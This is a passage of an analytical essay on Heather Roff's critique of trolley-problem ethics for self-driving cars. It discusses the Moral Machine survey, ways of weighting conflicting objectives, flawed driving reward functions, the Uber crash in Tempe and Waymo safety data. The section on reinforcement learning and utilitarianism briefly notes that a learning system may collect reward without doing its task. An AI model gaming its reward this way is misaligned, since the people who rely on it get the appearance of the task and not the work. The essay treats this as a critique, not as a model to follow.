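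### From opinion to policy

Roff discusses the Moral Machine in only one footnote, where she calls its premise "faulty". She cites the website and not the *Nature* paper, which had appeared less than two months before her essay, so she is objecting to the idea and not to the findings. She objects partly because she finds the dilemmas unrealistic. Awad and colleagues partly concede this. They call their assumption that a car knows every outcome "technologically unrealistic" and say they needed it to keep the project manageable.

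Her other, more serious objection is that asking people what they would do only shows what they think, which may differ from what they ought to do. Researchers can model moral dilemmas this way indefinitely, but she asks whether people want to model them or solve them. In another footnote, she accepts that most respondents to a survey of philosophers would flip the switch, but denies that this makes it right.

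In her essay *Artificial Intelligence: Power to the People* (2019), which includes a section called "The Impossibility of a Moral Machine?", Roff follows the philosopher David Hume in arguing that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". An AI system learns from data about how the world is, so she concludes that it can never work out from those data alone how anyone ought to act.

In an interview with the Carnegie Council that year, Roff said that a representative sample of how Americans treat minorities could be morally terrible, so developers who want a system to behave better than people do may need to bias the data deliberately. They first have to decide "what right looks like". This fits her argument about trolley training, but it also shows that moral disagreement need not stop developers. People disagree about fairness to minorities too, yet developers can choose a standard, defend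 it and select data to match.

Hume's argument also allows the use of surveys if a moral premise accompanies them, and the Moral Machine's defenders offer one. Awad and colleagues argue that self-driving cars could spare people much harm, but only if the public accepts them. If citizens rejected the ethicists' rules and refused to use the cars, the ethicists' work would be useless. On this view, public opinion matters even when it is wrong, because it affects whether the cars succeed. This is a good reason to find out what people will tolerate. But visitors to the Moral Machine website said only which outcome they preferred, not whether they would refuse to buy a car that did something else, so the results do not show how much acceptance depends on crash rules.

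Noothigattu and colleagues, including Awad and two of his co-authors on the *Nature* paper, proposed a voting system that would use people's answers to predict how they would vote on a new dilemma. The car would then take the winning option. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), LaCroix contrasts this proposal with Awad's statement that the original project was purely descriptive. He objects that researchers who judge a car's ethics by its agreement with a survey are substituting opinions for moral facts.

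Noothigattu and colleagues could reply that they proposed a vote because people disagree about the moral facts. A vote can settle a disagreement fairly even if the majority is sometimes mistaken. But a fair vote needs a fair electorate, and the website's self-selected visitors were not one. The vote would also need limits, or the car might favour executives over homeless people because the voters did.

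Researchers still use the Moral Machine as a benchmark. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives language models 10,000 of these dilemmas and measures how far their preferences on the nine factors are from the human average. A low score means that a model agrees with the website's visitors, but LaCroix's objection implies that this agreement doesn't make the model's judgments right.

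Other researchers doubt that the website measured even public opinion correctly, because visitors had to choose one group or the other. According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued that adding up forced choices may not show how people want cars to behave. They had also given people the option to treat the lives equally. Awad and colleagues replied that the answers depend heavily on how researchers word that option.

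In three experiments on crashes that set one life against many, Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) found robust support for a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival. The preference persisted when they framed the choice differently. With one passenger and five pedestrians, this rule would kill three people on average, whereas always saving the larger group would kill one. People who favour the rule are therefore willing to accept more deaths for the sake of equal chances. A voting system that learned only from the Moral Machine would miss this preference, because the website gave visitors no way to express it.

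## Which design choices does Roff think matter more?

Roff begins her alternative to the trolley problem with a pun on "value function", writing that people need to make sure the software maximises society's values as well as its own value function. The pun is a little loose, because engineers choose the rewards and not the value function itself. But it leads to a good question about what the rewards should be for and how much each should count.

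Designers want a self-driving car to avoid crashes, but also to arrive on time, ride smoothly and save energy. These objectives conflict. For example, a car built only to avoid crashes would never drive anywhere. Roff points out that engineers therefore have to rank the objectives or trade them off, and that their choice of mathematical method favours some kinds of behaviour over others. She doesn't show how this happens, but a small example can.

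### Three ways to combine objectives

Suppose parked vans often block the view at a pedestrian crossing, and designers must choose how fast their cars will pass it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Speed | Injuries per million passes | Delay per pass | Total cost if an injury counts as 1 million seconds | Total cost if an injury counts as 3 million seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1 | 6 seconds | 7 million | 9 million |
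| 30 km/h | 3 | 2 seconds | 5 million | 11 million |
| 40 km/h | 10 | 0 seconds | 10 million | 30 million |

For the last two columns, the designers weight each injury as a number of seconds of delay and add everything up over a million passes. With the same road and sensors, the best speed depends on that weight. It is 30 km/h if an injury counts as 1 million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and 20 km/h if it counts as 3 million. The answer changes at 2 million seconds, and below about 286,000 seconds 40 km/h is best.

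Another method is strict priority. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that maximise the most important reward first and use the next one only to choose among policies that tie. If avoiding injuries comes first, 20 km/h is preferred to 30 km/h however long the delay, and 10 km/h would be preferred to both if it were safer. Designers can relax this rule by accepting, for example, up to 3 injuries per million passes and choosing the fastest speed within that limit. They then get 30 km/h, but they have to justify the limit.

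A Pareto comparison rejects an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It would reject a car that passed at 30 km/h but braked clumsily, with 4 injuries and a 3-second delay. It rejects none of the three speeds in the table, because going faster reduces the delay but increases the danger. These speeds form the Pareto front, and somebody still has to choose among them.

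Weights can also rule out a compromise without anyone intending it, so Roff is right that the mathematics itself can favour certain behaviour. As *gTLO* (2022) explains, weighted sums can find only the policies on convex parts of the Pareto front. Suppose the delay at 30 km/h were 5 seconds instead of 2. That speed would still be on the front, since 20 km/h is slower and 40 km/h is more dangerous. But for 30 km/h to score better than 20 km/h, an injury would have to count for less than 500,000 seconds, and for it to score better than 40 km/h, more than about 714,000. No weight meets both conditions, so designers who thought 30 km/h a sensible compromise could not reach it by adjusting the weight.

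### How engineers have set the numbers

Sarah Thornton, an engineer at Stanford, worked on almost the same problem in the year Roff's essay appeared. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) used a POMDP to set a car's speed as it approached a crosswalk hidden by a large vehicle. The car earned 100 points for reaching the end of its route, lost 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, and lost 5 for exceeding 6 metres per second when it could not see anyone crossing.

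Thornton simulated a pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle. A simpler controller, which slowed the car according to how much of the scene it couldn't see, sped up again too early and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The POMDP car instead slowed to about 2 metres per second and crept up behind the parked vehicle until it was too close to steer around it. Nobody could have predicted this from the three reward numbers alone, because it also depended on the steering software, which planned less far ahead at low speeds and could no longer find a way past.

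In June 2018, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues published *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, in which they started from safety, legality and mobility and connected these values to engineering specifications. They then tested the speed controller in a real car on a closed course. Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), added a second round of design. It also matched fixed rules with duty-based ethics and numerical costs with consequentialism, and used virtue ethics to help set the weights for following a path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. Roff also recommends value-sensitive design and lists values from privacy to beauty, but she does not turn any of them into a specification.

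Other researchers have been less careful. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from published research on reinforcement learning. Of the nine for which they could calculate the relevant scores, seven scored a car that crashed halfway through its trip higher than one that stayed parked.

The other two failed a stricter test, which measures how often a car could crash before the reward function stopped favouring driving over staying parked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staying parked scores 0, a successful trip scores 10 and a crash scores −90. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then averages 0, the same as a parked car, so the reward function favours driving at any lower crash rate. To lower that limit to one crash in 100,000 trips, the designers would need a crash penalty of about 1 million. Even the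 strictest of the nine reward functions favoured driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do.

These reward functions came from research projects, including one set in a racing game, and not from cars on sale. A low crash penalty can also make sense early in training, because a car that drives badly and is heavily penalized for each crash may learn never to move. But all eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no safety standards that defined safety in a form designers could use for a reward. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely had described its learning problem thoroughly. These findings are good evidence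 for Roff's demand that engineers disclose and defend their objectives.

### The crash in Tempe

Roff also worries about what engineers assume about human behaviour. Following the philosopher Michel Foucault, she uses "norm" to mean both a moral standard and an unspoken expectation that shapes how people act and judge one another. Such expectations get into large datasets, where they are hard to notice. The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg shows how dangerous a mistaken expectation can be.

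The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2019 that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she walked a bicycle across the road. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path correctly. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

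The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

None of this resembles a choice between two victims. The one-second pause is the kind of tradeoff Roff wants people to examine, because it reduced needless emergency stops but delayed braking in real emergencies. The missing allowance for people who cross elsewhere fits her concern about norms. But the board gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and it also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised its operators. A published list of objectives might have revealed the pause, but not the discarded tracking data or the poor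 supervision, so Roff's emphasis on objectives is too narrow even for a crash that otherwise supports her argument.

### How many lives, and whose?

Roff estimates that self-driving cars could prevent at least 12,000 deaths a year in the United States if everyone used them. That is 40% of 30,000, based on more than 30,000 road deaths a year and a finding that alcohol, drugs, distraction or fatigue plays a part in over 40% of fatal crashes. This assumes that the cars would prevent every such crash, although some of those drivers would have crashed anyway, and that they would cause no new kind of fatal crash. It also leaves out crashes caused by sober, alert drivers, which the cars might prevent. Roff has no basis for "at least", because the true number could be lower or higher.

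Recent data make a large reduction plausible. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo researchers reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. By the end of June 2026, Waymo cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The company's benchmark for human drivers implies about 58 such crashes over the same distance.

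But these figures can't confirm Roff's estimate. They come from one company in five urban areas, the human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the headline results combine deaths with serious injuries. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so 30,000 deaths is about one per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect only about three deaths if humans drove Waymo's whole distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

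Hölzer (2025), who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, warns in *Enter Technico* that self-driving cars could reduce crashes overall while shifting risk from their occupants to pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's figures show no such shift. Crashes with injuries fell by 93% for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists, compared with 82% overall. The smallest reduction, 48%, was for rear-end crashes.

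Roff's other concerns have less to do with crashes. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted that shops would send self-driving cars to customers as mobile corner stores. Roff doubts that these stores would serve "food deserts", where people on low incomes live far from a supermarket, because residents who can't afford transport may not be able to afford delivery either. She doesn't estimate delivery prices, and cheap driverless delivery could make these neighbourhoods worth serving.

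She also questions the hope that cities will turn parking garages into parks. Cities might instead build overpasses, or even the electric fences one researcher suggested, to keep pedestrians out of the cars' way. And if strangers share cars, companies may want to watch them during rides to prevent crime and harassment, which would reduce passengers' privacy.

These are real choices, but they are made outside the car's reward function. A retailer sets the delivery price, and a city council approves the overpass. Roff's pun on "value function" makes them sound more like software decisions than they are. Still, city planning can change the tradeoffs that software designers face. Roff cites the philosopher Allen Wood, who observed that few people would face a trolley dilemma if railways had safer trolleys and kept people off the tracks and bystanders away from the switches. Similarly, a council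 that banned parking beside the blocked crossing might reduce injuries at every speed in the table.

### Does the trolley question return?

Roff denies that choosing between objectives brings back the trolley problem. She calls this choice "a technological value choice" about how a system selects its actions. But the weight given to an objective can affect who gets hurt as well as how many people do. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024) points out that every manoeuvre in ordinary traffic redistributes risk among road users.

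Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who had all worked on the Moral Machine, argued in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019) that this does bring the trolley question back, in a statistical form. They compared a car's software to a bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects the vehicle and its occupants but makes a collision more dangerous for a pedestrian. Nobody who fits a bull bar chooses a victim, and it may be impossible to tell whether the bar changed the outcome of a particular crash. But over many crashes it changes who dies, which gave regulators in Europe a reason to restrict bull bars.

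Software can have the same effect through a car's position in its lane. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car is passing between a lorry and a cyclist. If it stays close to the cyclist, a million such passes injure 4 cyclists and 1 passenger. If it moves towards the lorry, they injure 2 of each. The second position causes fewer injuries in total, but designers who count each passenger's injury three times will choose the first, because its weighted total is 7 rather than 8. They may have a commercial reason to weight injuries this way. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) cites survey evidence that most consumers would rather buy a car that puts its occupants first. The chapter argues that cars must not favour their occupants over people in other vehicles, because doing so would be unfair.

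Roff has a partial answer, since the mismatches she lists mean that no single pass is a trolley case. She also says in her conclusion that trolley cases "fail to scale", but the statistical version resembles them because of its scale. If a position injures four people per million passes on average, the chance that a million passes injure nobody is about 2%. A company with a large fleet can therefore be nearly certain that its choice will injure some people and spare others. It then faces much the same question as the one in Thomson's bystander case, which is whether only the total matters or whether it is worse to move a risk onto someone than to leave it where it was.

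*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) shows that engineers can program a choice about how to distribute risk. It compared two planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios. One minimised only the car's own risk, and the other was meant to distribute risk fairly. People outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced significantly lower risks with the second planner. Its designers had to decide what counts as fair before they could program it.

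Germany's legislators also addressed unavoidable harm. According to Hölzer, their 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a car's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must take into account the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If every option threatens human life, it may not weight people differently based on their personal characteristics.

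The third condition rules out preferences for the young or the wealthy, which many visitors to the Moral Machine expressed. But the conditions don't settle whether a car may swerve into one person to save five. Reducing harm seems to favour swerving, but someone who gives special weight to not killing a bystander would object.

Hölzer would avoid most such choices by making cars brake by default. He notes that a United Nations regulation for less automated cars already restricts swerving. A swerve must be at least as safe as braking for everyone, must not cause a collision in the car's predicted path, and must not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. Braking by default is sensible in emergencies, since a swerving car may hit someone it has not detected, but designers must still decide how much room to give the cyclist beforehand.

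### Reinforcement learning and utilitarianism

Roff returned to the problem of conflicting objectives in *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020). She argues that a reinforcement learning system resembles a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by how much pleasure it will produce. The system's equivalent of pleasure is reward, and it searches for the actions that will produce the most reward.

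Roff thinks utilitarians and learning systems fail in similar ways. A utilitarian may violate someone's rights to increase the total good, and a learning system may damage things its reward doesn't account for. A system may also find a way to collect reward without doing its task. She compares this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give people any pleasant experience they wanted while they accomplished nothing. Someone who cared only about pleasure would have to choose to use the machine.

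Reinforcement learning resembles utilitarianism more in its maximising than in its moral content. Utilitarians generally hold that everyone's welfare counts, and counts equally. Reinforcement learning doesn't require either. Engineers could reward a car only for its owner's comfort, and it would maximise that reward without being utilitarian. They could also add fixed rules, as Thornton did in her thesis and Waymo does with its separate safety checks.

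Roff's point about multiple objectives is a bigger problem for her own proposal. She writes that giving a system several objectives doesn't provide a principled way to choose among them. In a footnote she calls strict priority, linear preferences and Pareto dominance arbitrary ways of deciding. The blocked crossing partly supports this, since each method needs a weight, a ranking or a final choice that the mathematics can't supply. But a weight isn't arbitrary if someone has good reasons for it, and those reasons have to come from ethics or politics.

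Her tentative remedies have the same problem. She suggests adding a "trump" value, such as fairness, to decide conflicts. If fairness always wins, this is strict priority again, a method she has just called arbitrary. She also suggests that a system might learn moderation and stop when it has "had enough" reward, but somebody would have to decide how much is enough.

Later researchers have tried to represent the people whose interests conflict. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) considers a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road where solid lines forbid overtaking. It scores each possible path separately against the priorities of policymakers, vulnerable road users and passengers. This makes it easier to see where the groups disagree, but somebody still has to decide how much each group's score should count.

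Roff does not say who should make the final decision, or how to settle disagreements that remain after everyone has spoken. She says only that people must identify and contest society's values before engineers build them into cars, and that the humanities, social sciences and policy should contribute. If a company followed her advice and published its weights, people living near the blocked crossing could find out that it counted an injury as 1 million seconds of delay. But her proposal gives them no way to work out whether the figure should be 3 million, and no procedure for making the company change it.
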